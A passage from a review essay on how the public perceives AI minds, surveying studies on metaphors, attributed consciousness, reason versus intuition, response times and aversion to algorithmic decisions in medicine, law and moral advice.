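The study of metaphors by Cheng and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They concluded from the answers of over 12,000 Americans that people generally see AI as warm as well as competent. Besides the tool, the brain and the search engine, the common metaphors were an assistant (8 percent), a robot (8), a computer (7) and a library (5). Only 2 percent compared AI to a friend, 1 percent to a god and 0.5 percent to a thief. Of the 20 groups of metaphors, only the thief group scored as cold on average, and it still scored as competent.

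The scores come from software that turns text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers averaged the lists for their warm words and for their cold words, then subtracted the cold average from the warm one to get a direction that runs from cold to warm. They gave each metaphor a score between −1 and 1 for how closely its list points in that direction, and another score for competence.

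The software misjudged some answers. One person warned that AI is like a gentle, loving dog that may suddenly bite, and the software scored this as warm. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but not if people tend to describe their worries in friendly words.

The more important reason the result doesn't contradict the mind ratings is that psychologists use "warmth" to mean seeming friendly, trustworthy and caring. A helpful machine can seem friendly to a person who doesn't think it feels anything. For example, the person who called AI a genius friend with little emotional capacity belongs to the "friend" group, which is among the warmest.

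Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like a metaphor is by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would be more likely than "it" in place of "AI". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. A human-like score mostly shows that the person chose a human role. People who called AI an assistant often meant that they could give it jobs to do and should check its work.

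Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and the average warmth score by 41 percent, while the competence score fell by 8 percent. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. The increase in warmth may be smaller than it sounds, because the scale passes through zero and even a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would be 40 percent. The change in the kinds of metaphor is easier to interpret. More Americans were comparing AI to someone they could talk to. Different people took part each month, and the researchers can't say what caused the change, but ChatGPT and its rivals were spreading quickly at the time.

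Interviews suggest that people understand AI largely by comparing it with themselves. Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology study. Both groups explained AI using ideas about "humanness", the traits that people think distinguish humans from other intelligent actors. Turkle heard much the same from computer users forty years earlier. The experts used slightly different wording but had similar perceptions, so a lack of technical knowledge does not seem to be the only reason people describe AI by what separates it from humans.

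### Do people think chatbots are conscious?

Surveys about consciousness provide the strongest challenge to the idea that most people see AI as unfeeling. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked Americans whether ChatGPT has phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective states such as seeing red or being in pain. About two-thirds attributed at least some to it, and Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* reported this as a widespread belief that ChatGPT is conscious.

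In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a Polish study that followed the American one, 1,736 people rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74 percent attributed "at least minimal consciousness" to it. That group seems to include everyone who answered above 1, in which case a person who chose 5 counts the same as a person who chose 95. Many of the 74 percent may have meant only that they couldn't rule consciousness out.

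A plainer question produces a much lower figure. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey by Anthis and colleagues in which 10 percent of Americans believed that ChatGPT is sentient, defined as able to have positive and negative experiences, and 20 percent believed that at least some existing AI is. So although perhaps two-thirds of Americans would rate ChatGPT above zero, only about one in ten would say that it has feelings.

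The word "consciousness" adds to the confusion. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers acknowledged that non-experts don't understand the word as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. In the 2007 survey, consciousness loaded almost equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69), but Weisman's participants grouped "being conscious" with hunger and pain. Some people who call ChatGPT slightly conscious may mean that it feels, and others that it is aware of what they typed. The second group could hold the popular picture of AI without contradicting themselves.

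In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributing experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributing intelligence. People may become more impressed by what a chatbot can do without becoming more inclined to think that it feels. If many of them are already unsure whether it does, they may change their minds more easily than people who have never considered the question.

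### Is unfeeling AI still the majority view?

The most recent ratings come from Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They recruited passers-by at fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum for a study of AI companions, which are chatbots made for friendship or romance. Before the participants met one, they rated AI in general on the 2007 capacities, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 4.24 for agency, just above the midpoint of 4, and 2.31 for experience. The standard deviation was 1.06 for both, so

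d = (4.24 − 2.31) / 1.06 ≈ 1.8

This is a very large difference, and in the direction that the popular picture predicts.

At least 72 percent of the participants tended to disagree that AI feels. The average score for experience was 2.31 out of 7, and the highest was 4.7. A few extreme answers can pull an average down, so the average alone does not show what most people think. But with a standard deviation of 1.06, at most 28 percent can have scored 4 or higher, whatever the shape of the distribution. (This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far above an average.)

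So most of these people still saw AI as unfeeling. They were not a representative sample, and people who stop for a study about AI companions may be unusually curious about them. But such people would probably see more feeling in AI than others do, and the 10 percent in the national survey is consistent with that. There is less evidence that people think AI has agency, since the average of 4.24 was close to neutral.

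What people say in a survey may also differ from how they behave. Banks and Li point to studies in which people treat a machine as if it had a mind but deny that it has one when asked. Someone can apologise to a chatbot and still sincerely say that it has no feelings to hurt. Surveys measure people's stated beliefs, which probably shape their answers about rules for AI but may not guide how they act during a conversation with a chatbot.

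### Use, age and country

Live Science reports that in the American consciousness survey, people who used tools like ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to them. In the 1960s, Neisser's users at MIT had shown few signs of treating their computer as a person. Today's chatbots answer in fluent sentences, so using them may have a different effect. But people who already sense a mind in a chatbot may also enjoy it more and therefore use it more often.

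Two studies tested whether contact with a chatbot changes how much mind people attribute to it, and their results differed. In one, described by Ladak and colleagues, Jacobs and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT before and after reading three short prompts and its replies. Ratings of both agency and experience rose, although agency stayed higher. In the other, Banks and Li had participants talk for 15 minutes to "Jackie", a companion they had set up in Replika. Afterwards Jackie averaged 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience, no higher than AI in general had scored beforehand. Ratings of one chatbot and of AI in general are not directly comparable, and some participants had read in advance that Jackie had no mind or emotion, which may have kept the scores down. Still, after talking to Jackie, participants on average did not think it could feel.

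How conscious a chatbot seems may depend more on what it writes than on how long people spend with it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a paper that also reviews research on AI, reports that people attribute more consciousness to a system when it admits that it might be wrong, writes in an emotional tone or refers to its own past. Companies can add or remove all of these features, so a redesign could change how much feeling users see in AI without changing what the system can do.

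Older adults seem to attribute less mind to AI than younger adults do, but to describe it in more human terms. Older people in the Polish survey were slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT's consciousness, and Banks and Li cite research in which people attributed less mind to AI the older they were. But Cheng and colleagues found that older Americans used more human-like metaphors, and that those over 38 were more likely than younger adults to compare AI to a friend. People can make that comparison without thinking AI is conscious. A researcher who studied only metaphors would therefore conclude that older people see more of a person in AI, the opposite of what consciousness ratings alone would suggest.

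Weisman and colleagues report that children distinguish body, heart and mind by the age of seven to nine. Younger children already tell machines apart. *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children's conceptualization of social robots* describes a study in which children aged 4 and 11 had different beliefs about the agency of a Roomba, Alexa and a small humanoid robot called NAO. The article also reports that children and adults attribute more physical and emotional feeling to humanoid robots than to robots with mechanical faces. A child who first meets AI as a talking toy may therefore picture it differently from one who first meets it as a search box.

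Children also act on these distinctions. In *The Minds That Matter*, an experiment with robots described as having different abilities, children gradually came to prefer the robot with "mind" abilities as a source for the names of unfamiliar objects. They seem to have grasped that thinking, more than feeling, makes someone a good source of information. This doesn't show that children believe real machines are unfeeling, since the researchers told them what each robot could do.

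Comparisons between countries are scarce. The Polish figure of 74 percent is a little higher than the American two-thirds, but the samples differ, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of a difference between Poles and Americans. Within Poland, more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning ones attributed slightly more consciousness to ChatGPT. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* notes that people in quite different cultures separate bodily sensation from thought, so the idea of a mind that thinks without feeling should make sense to people almost anywhere. But nearly all the ratings of actual AI systems come from the United States, so we can't tell from them whether people elsewhere would rate ChatGPT level with a rock.

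## Do people think AI reasons without intuition?

A mind without feelings could still have hunches, so we cannot infer from low ratings for experience whether people think AI has intuition. The most direct evidence on how people think AI makes decisions comes from *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, which reports three experiments by researchers at University College Dublin.

In the first study, 100 people rated what AI or a typical person bases decisions on, from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). AI averaged 8.35, almost at the end of the scale, while a typical person averaged 4.33, only slightly to the feeling side of the midpoint. The difference was very large (d ≈ 3.3). Participants also agreed more about AI (SD = 0.86) than about people (SD = 1.48). The researchers conclude that people see AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion, but the ratings support the claim about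 AI much better than the claim about humans.

In the next experiment, 101 people rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that AI decides largely on rational arguments, and how much they agreed that it decides largely on feelings. They rated a typical person the same way. The researchers subtracted the reason rating from the feeling rating, so a negative score means more reason than feeling. AI averaged −5.78 and a typical person 1.68.

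Subtracting one rating from the other hides their separate values, but a difference of −5.78 still limits what the two averages could be. On a scale from 1 to 9, average agreement that AI decides on feelings can have been at most 3.22 (9 minus 5.78), and average agreement that it decides on rational arguments must have been at least 6.78 (1 plus 5.78). People therefore thought that AI uses reason more than feeling, and on average they also disagreed that it relies heavily on feelings.

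### An unfair offer from a machine

The third experiment tested whether this belief affects what people do. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair.

The researchers told 630 participants that they would play one round for a dollar, against either another participant or a recently developed AI. Every participant in fact got the same offer of 10 cents, with 90 cents for the other player. Among the 626 people in the final analysis, 49.2 percent of those who thought the offer came from an AI accepted it, compared with 37.5 percent of those who thought it came from a person. About half of those who thought they were playing an AI still gave up the 10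 cents to reject its offer.

Afterwards, participants rated how much the other player had relied on reason and on feeling. They again saw the AI as more rational than the person, but the difference was much smaller than before. The paper lists standard deviations in place of effect sizes here too, so the table's last column gives effect sizes recalculated from the averages.

| What people rated | Average | Neutral point | Standard deviation | d from neutral |
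|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general (first experiment) | 8.35 | 5 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| Typical person (first experiment) | 4.33 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.45 |
| AI in general (second experiment) | −5.78 | 0 | 2.16 | 2.7 |
| Typical person (second experiment) | 1.68 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.69 |
| AI that made the offer | −1.27 | 0 | 4.52 | 0.28 |
| Person who made the offer | 1.48 | 0 | 4.19 | 0.35 |

People nearly all agreed about AI in general, but they disagreed widely about an AI that had just offered them a tenth of the money. Perhaps some read greed or spite into the offer. The general belief may be partly a stereotype that people repeat when asked about "AI" and partly set aside when they deal with a particular system.

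The researchers also ran a mediation analysis to test whether seeing the AI as more rational could statistically account for people accepting its offers more often. They multiplied how much more rational people thought the AI was than the person by how much more often people accepted an offer when they thought its proposer was rational. The result was clearly above zero, and the researchers say it accounts for the full difference in acceptance. Their own figures suggest the share is closer to 70 percent. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of accepting, the AI's total advantage was 0.48, of which about 0.33 was attributed to belief in its rationality. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that other causes may also contribute.

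Participants rated the proposer after they had accepted or rejected the offer, so those who accepted may have called the proposer rational to justify taking 10 cents. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest measuring the belief a few days before the game.

In *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza also mention that people may not expect a machine to follow norms of fairness. Rejecting an offer also punishes a person by costing them 90 cents, while it is hard to see what an AI would lose. In a summary for policymakers, the researchers go further than the paper and write that the analysis confirmed that belief in the AI's rationality drove the change, and not just the fact that the other player wasn't human. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because it had no human player whom participants had reason to think of as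 unemotional. The paper proposes that comparison as a future study.

### Is reason the opposite of intuition?

The Dublin scale contrasts reason with feeling, which is a different distinction from deliberation versus intuition. A nurse who spends a week working out how she would feel in each of two jobs is deliberating, but she might belong near "feeling" on the scale because she is deliberating about feelings. A chess master who sees the right move at once is using intuition, but might belong near "reason" because emotion has little to do with the choice.

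Someone could therefore give AI a 9 and still believe that it recognises patterns instantly, without steps it could explain. The researchers say the idea that reason corresponds to slow thinking and feeling to fast thinking still needs testing.

How much the ratings show depends on what people mean by intuition. People who deny that AI decides on feelings are probably also denying that it has gut feelings. But the ratings provide almost no evidence about whether people think AI has common sense or an expert's quick recognition. Researchers have very rarely asked people directly whether AI has intuition in any of these senses, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on closely related questions.

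### How would a computer judge a case?

One way to test whether people think AI reasons without intuition is to ask if they expect a computer to share an intuition that most people have. Suppose a bus has killed a woman's dog, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 80 percent of the buses in the area. Now suppose the only evidence is instead a witness who saw a blue bus and who is right 80 percent of the time. People think the company is about equally likely to be responsible in both cases, but they are much more willing to find it guilty based on the witness. In a 1992 experiment by Wells, 67 percent would find it guilty based on the witness and only 8 percent based on the ownership figures. Later studies found smaller gaps.

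The ownership figure is a base rate, a fact about buses in general, while the witness describes the bus that hit the dog. Many people sense that a company should not lose a case just because it owns a lot of buses, even if they can't say exactly why. In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) suspected that people would not expect a computer to make this distinction. In six experiments, 2,664 Americans predicted how a human judge and an autonomous computer would decide such cases.

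The first four experiments did not support the idea. Participants expected the computer to prefer the witness about as much as the human judge did. But they expected it to be more likely than the judge to find the company guilty, whichever kind of evidence it had. In the second experiment, they rated the likelihood of a conviction on a scale from 1 to 7, at 5.30 for the computer and 4.61 for the human judge. People asked what they would do themselves averaged 4.36.

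The fifth experiment gave a different result. Participants rated the human judge 0.53 points more likely to act on a witness than on a base rate, but expected no clear difference from the computer. English and colleagues say this surprised them, because they had already given up on their hypothesis. They noticed that the earlier experiments had shown cartoon-like pictures of the judges, while the fifth used only text.

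They tested this explanation in a sixth experiment with 935 people. The numbers show how much more likely participants thought each judge was to punish the company based on a witness's word than on a base rate.

| Judge | With cartoon | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Computer | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The cartoon did not change what people expected of the human judge, but it led them to expect more humanlike judgement from the computer. English and colleagues suggest that people treated the illustrated version as fiction, where computers often think like humans. The two text-only results agree, and the cartoons explain why the first four experiments came out differently, so the finding is probably sound. The belief also seems easy to shift, since adding a drawing was enough to make people expect a computer to recognise a distinction they otherwise expected it to miss.

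Participants expected the computer to be readier to decide in all six experiments, so this finding was more consistent. It held for rewards as well as punishments. In the fifth experiment, half of the participants read about a taxi that had rushed an injured woman to hospital, and predicted whether the judge would reward the company. They thought the computer was more likely to give a reward, by 0.50 points, compared with 0.88 points when the decision was about punishment.

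English and colleagues think people may believe a computer cannot feel unsure. On this view, a human judge with weak evidence might hold back because something seems wrong, but a machine would calculate that 80 percent is more than half and give its verdict. That belief is close to the idea that AI has no intuition. But the researchers did not ask participants for their reasons, and some may instead have thought that computers apply rules strictly.

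### Fast and slow machines

Popular books such as Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describe the human mind as mixing quick intuition and slow deliberation. Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in *Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2020) that people apply an everyday version of this idea to machines. In their account, people associate slow thinking with explicit rules, reasons the thinker can give, and the ability to correct a first impression. They associate fast thinking with taking in a lot of information at once and reaching a conclusion that is hard to explain.

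According to Bonnefon and Rahwan, people have traditionally thought of machines as slow thinkers in this sense, however quickly they run. A program that works out a tax bill in a thousandth of a second still goes through the rules one by one. This would help explain why people trust machines more with tasks that seem to need rules than with tasks that seem to need intuition.

But Bonnefon and Rahwan thought this picture might soon change. News reports increasingly described AI as a "black box" that learns from huge amounts of data and cannot give its reasons, which is much closer to the everyday idea of intuition. Developers who use the analogy already tend to class deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's chatbots, as fast thinking. If the public comes to agree, people could start to believe that AI has intuition while still believing that it feels nothing.

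It is unclear whether this has happened. Bonnefon and Rahwan wrote that research had yet to answer whether people see black-box algorithms as the equivalent of human intuition. They also knew of no systematic work on what people ordinarily believe about fast and slow thinking, even in humans. Their article is best read as a set of hypotheses, some of which later experiments can help test.

### What people read into a pause

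Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested how response time affects people's trust in predictions from humans and algorithms. In seven studies with 1,928 people, participants judged slow predictions from humans to be more accurate than quick ones, but they judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them.

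People took a slow response as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms, but they drew different conclusions about quality. Perhaps they expected prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so a delay suggested a problem. Bonnefon and Rahwan suggest instead that people judge machines on a different timescale. Fifteen years is a short life for a human but a long one for a dog. Similarly, fifteen seconds may seem quick for a person but slow for a machine, and a machine that takes fifteen minutes may seem broken.

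People trusted quick answers from an algorithm more than slow ones, the opposite of how they judged humans. They probably thought a fast machine was calculating easily rather than guessing, since they should have trusted a quick answer less if they had taken it for a hunch. This fits the popular picture of AI better than many direct ratings do, because nobody had to answer a question about how AI thinks.

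A more recent study at New York University's Tandon engineering school points in the opposite direction. People saw slower AI answers as more thoughtful, according to the university's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2026). The newspaper also reports a warning that designers could slow a model down to make it look more powerful than it is. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* raises a similar concern, that people may trust slow systems too much even if their answers are no better.

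The two findings may both be right, because the systems and the questions were different. An answer can seem thoughtful without seeming more accurate. Efendić's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* covers systems ranging from simple rules to statistical models and decision-support software. People may expect such software to produce a number at once, but expect a chatbot to need time to compose advice. The public may also have got used to waiting, since developers now improve language models by giving them more computing time to work through a problem.

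If that is what has changed, people may increasingly see AI as deliberating with effort, the way humans do, and not just calculating. They would then have even more reason to think of it as a mind that reasons, but less reason to think it reasons effortlessly.

### Is a good record skill or luck?

Another approach is to show people a record of successes and failures and see what they expect next. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people for an online experiment. They removed the fastest and slowest and analysed the answers of the remaining 810. Each participant saw 24 series of eight outcomes and decided after each series whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same series, but the researchers told one group that the outcomes were an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they were a person's predictions,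 and a third that they were rolls of dice.

People can make two opposite mistakes when predicting a series of outcomes. They may believe in a "hot hand" and expect a run of successes to continue, or they may commit the gambler's fallacy and expect the run to end. Earlier research suggests that they lean towards the hot hand when they think the outcomes come from human skill, and towards the gambler's fallacy when they think the outcomes come from chance. The question was whether people would judge AI's outcomes more like those of human skill or those of chance.

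People judged the AI much as they judged the human forecaster. They counted on another success more often when a series contained mostly successes than when it contained mostly failures, by 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. When the successes came late in the series, people were about 14 points less likely to count on another one from the dice, but the timing made almost no difference for the AI or the human.

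Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", with some intention of its own but less than a person has. They have strong evidence that people distinguish AI from dice, but much weaker evidence that people distinguish it from a human. The 5-point difference between AI and human was not significant when they compared the averages, though it was in a more detailed model that used every decision separately.

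People could also have answered as they did without seeing any intention in AI. A thermometer that has been right six times out of eight is probably fairly good, so it is reasonable to rely on it again. It would have been reasonable to learn from the dice too. The researchers had told participants that each series of rolls had to beat an unknown but fixed number, so a series with many successes probably had an easy number to beat. People may have reacted more to the AI than to the dice because they associate AI with ability and dice with pure luck.

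The experiment offers only weak evidence about whether people think AI lacks intuition. If people imagined that human forecasters have inspired days and that an AI applies the same method every time, a late run of successes should have impressed them more when it came from a human. Herold and colleagues found no sign of this. But late runs also had little effect on what people expected of the humans, so participants showed hardly any belief in inspired days even for human forecasters.

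At the end, participants could choose an AI or a person for their last series. Most of those who had seen dice chose the AI, as did most of those who had seen human predictions. At least for predicting share prices, people did not seem to miss any quality they think human forecasters have and machines lack.

### Can a lack of intuition count in AI's favour?

People seem to think better of those who don't rely on intuition to solve hard problems, even though people who say that AI lacks intuition often mean it as a criticism. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies on this question, 11 with a total of 3,066 people and two with versions of ChatGPT.

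Participants read short descriptions of people who either reflected deeply or followed their intuition without spending much time or effort. Some descriptions added that the person's answers were very accurate or very inaccurate. Participants then rated each person from 0 to 10, usually on how good at reasoning and how smart the person was, and on how far they would follow that person's advice.

Participants consistently preferred deliberate thinkers to intuitive ones, even when both were equally accurate. This is surprising, because someone who gets the right answer without effort might seem more gifted. In one study, participants could win a one-pound bonus by correctly betting on which of the people they had read about would solve a problem. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports that they were far more likely to bet on a deliberate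 thinker.

Participants also preferred deliberation when they had only a few seconds to answer, and when they had to remember a pattern of crosses while answering, so the preference apparently does not depend on having time or attention to deliberate.

The phrase "without much time or effort" could make the intuitive person sound lazy, so in one study the researchers wrote that the person did not *need* to spend much time or effort. Another limit is that the instructions mentioned complex reasoning tasks. Oktar and Lombrozo found in *Deciding to be authentic* that people favour intuition for choices in which being true to oneself matters.

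The most important limitation is that all the thinkers in the descriptions were human. If the preference carries over to machines, people who believe that AI works step by step, without hunches that could mislead it, have a reason to trust it with hard problems. But they must believe that AI deliberates as well as that it lacks intuition, and a system that answers in a second may seem to use neither intuition nor deliberation. Research on response times suggests that people sometimes don't require machines to take their time, but nobody in those studies had to say whether the machine was deliberating.

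### Does AI want to keep running?

There is even less evidence on instinct. The closest to a direct question is in Shank and Gott's 2018 surveys, where people gave surprisingly high ratings to the statement that an AI "seeks continued functioning".

Vuong, La and colleagues (2023), in *How AI’s Self-Prolongation Influences People’s Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, used the same data to ask what goes with this belief. They compared it with answers to another statement, that the AI has a mind of its own. Among the 266 people, those who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with the other, and the link was stronger among people who were used to dealing with AI. Their estimate was

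mind = 1.12 + 0.58 × continue − 0.06 × unfamiliarity × continue

where "mind" and "continue" are the ratings of the two statements from 1 to 5, and "unfamiliarity" runs from 1 (extremely familiar with AI) to 5 (not familiar at all). For someone extremely familiar with AI, each extra point on "continue" therefore goes with 0.52 points more on "mind" (0.58 − 0.06). For someone who is not familiar at all, it goes with only 0.28 points more (0.58 − 0.30). Over the whole scale, this adds up to about 2.1 points for the first person and 1.1 for the second.

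These links are fairly strong, but the data don't justify the word "influences" in the title. Everyone answered both questions in the same survey, so people may have first decided that an AI had a mind of its own and then assumed it must want to survive. Or they may have come across a particularly lifelike system and agreed with every statement that made it sound alive.

The result for familiarity is even less certain, because the formula has no separate term for familiarity. If people who often use AI see more of a mind in it, whatever they think about its survival, this would show up in the formula as a stronger link between the two beliefs.

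People can agree that an AI seeks to keep functioning without attributing an instinct to it. Vuong and colleagues point out that programs often include virus protection or warn when power is low, and people might have had such features in mind when they agreed.

The study suggests that many people do not separate survival from autonomy as researchers' definitions do. Vuong and colleagues think this is because people have so little evidence when judging a machine's mind that they draw on what they know of living things, nearly all of which try to stay alive.

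## When do people want a human to decide?

People who picture AI as a mind that reasons without feeling should be willing to leave it some decisions but not others, but a general question cannot show whether they are. In a representative German survey from 2018, 79 percent said they preferred human decisions to those of algorithms, although 45 percent could not say what an algorithm was. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) cites that survey and adds two more, each with about 1,000 Germans. In March 2022, respondents preferred human authors for a wide range of the 18 news topics they were asked about, and they still did in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared.

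To find out which decisions people will leave to a machine, researchers have to ask about specific ones, such as which treatment to have or whom to date. Most experiments that do this are from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots became an everyday tool.

### Tasks that seem objective

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, meaning based more on opinion or intuition than on measurable facts. In one test, they ran online ads for financial advice and dating advice from either an algorithm or a person. People clicked on the two financial ads equally often, but clicked on the algorithm's dating ad less often than the human's. Online platforms decide who sees an ad, so the audiences may have differed. But four online laboratory studies in the same paper, with over 1,400 participants in total,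 supported the same conclusion.

How objective a task seems can change. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, reports that more people clicked on the algorithm's dating ad when it called measurable data the best way to choose whom to date.

When Castelo and colleagues made algorithms seem more capable of emotion, people also became more willing to use them for subjective tasks. This is some of the best evidence that algorithms' apparent lack of feeling itself puts people off.

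*Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (Longoni and Cian, 2022) found a similar division in shopping. People expected AI to be better than a human at recommending products for their practical qualities, but worse at recommending them for pleasure. In one experiment, people tasted two identical chocolate cakes, believing that an AI had chosen the ingredients for one and a human chocolatier had chosen them for the other. They rated the AI's cake as healthier but less tasty. But people who wanted a recommendation matched to their own unusual needs preferred a human even for practical products.

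### Being treated as a standard case

The wish for individual attention matters most in medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. Forty percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but only 26 percent did when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate.

They explain the gap by "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. If people simply thought machines were bad at medicine, they should have objected on behalf of other patients too, unless they cared less about those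 patients.

A published comment on the study pointed out that people preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject care from AI, only that resistance is one consideration among several, such as cost and performance. Preferring the human when the records are equal is still algorithm aversion, but better results from the AI can outweigh it.

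The aversion has persisted since chatbots arrived. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought it came from an AI. They also rated it lower when they thought a doctor had worked with an AI. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that a doctor's involvement removes the resistance. One possible reason is that the doctor clearly made the decision in the 2019 experiment, while "doctor and AI" leaves open how much the doctor did.

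Differences between people seem to matter less than differences between tasks. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how comfortable they would be relying on AI. Women were about 10 points less comfortable than men with AI for both medical diagnosis and driving. Socially conservative people were also less comfortable, but conservatism accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in answers about diagnosis and 4 percent in answers about driving. In later experiments, the political difference appeared only for tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences. High stakes may therefore make people wary of AI even when a task seems objective.

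### Decisions about right and wrong

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these decisions in all four areas, even when the decisions turned out well.

The researchers also asked how far people believed the machines could think and feel. People who objected more tended to think the machines could not fully do either, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the aversion. The popular picture of AI predicts the doubt about feeling, but not the doubt about thinking. Perhaps participants meant that a machine could calculate the consequences of an act without grasping why those consequences matter.

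People who dislike the idea of a machine sentencing someone may say that it has no real mind, because that sounds like a good reason. Bigman and Gray therefore tried changing how people saw the machine by describing it as able to feel, describing it as more expert, or limiting it to giving advice. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to remove. Seeing the machine as unable to feel is probably one cause of the aversion, but unlikely to be the only one.

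*Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 500 people in each country about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People said which human traits each job requires, such as warmth, fairness or competence, and to what extent AI could have them. The larger the gap between the traits a job requires and those they thought AI could have, the more they feared AI in that job. In nearly every country, people feared AI judges most and AI journalists least.

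The gap between what a job needs and what AI can offer explains more than a division between reasoning and feeling. Judges work with rules and evidence, which should suit a machine that reasons well, but people also want judges to be fair. The gap can also differ between two countries that picture AI the same way, because people there expect different things of the same job. But the results are correlations, and people who already feared AI judges may have rated AI as less fair for that reason.

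### Moral advice from chatbots

People often think highly of moral advice from recent chatbots. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 Americans moral evaluations written by people and by a language model, without saying which were which. The participants rated the model's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from a version of ChatGPT with advice from the New York Times ethics columnist. People rated the chatbot's advice as slightly more moral and more thoughtful.

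These results measure something different from Bigman and Gray's, so they don't reverse them. A reader who doesn't know that a machine wrote the advice cannot object to the machine. The reader also makes the final decision, whereas people in the 2018 studies were judging machines that would decide the fate of others.

When people know that advice comes from AI, they seem to remain wary. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. Trust was lowest when the adviser recommended harming one person to save several. People also expected AI to favour such choices more than humans would, as one might expect of a mind that calculates but does not feel.

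Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* that polished and empathetic language may explain why people think so well of chatbots' moral advice. They asked 758 people to imagine taking dilemmas to a chatbot. Those who found it more intelligent or more likeable also thought it better able to tell right from wrong, but did not see it as any more independent. So people can credit a chatbot with moral competence without believing that it has aims of its own. The survey did not measure whether people thought the chatbot could feel, or whether they would let it decide.

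### Choices that express who someone is

Some decisions harm nobody and raise no moral problem, yet people still think a person should make them alone. Oktar and Lombrozo suggest this is because the choice should come from the person's true self. In their 2022 paper, 654 people considered decisions in one of twelve areas, including romance, pets and investments. In the romantic case, they imagined meeting Alex, who felt right at once, and Taylor, who did not. They then imagined spending an afternoon with a relationship counsellor and a list of priorities, which gave Taylor a 65 percent match and Alex 35 percent. How much people thought they should trust their gut over the list depended strongly on the area of life.

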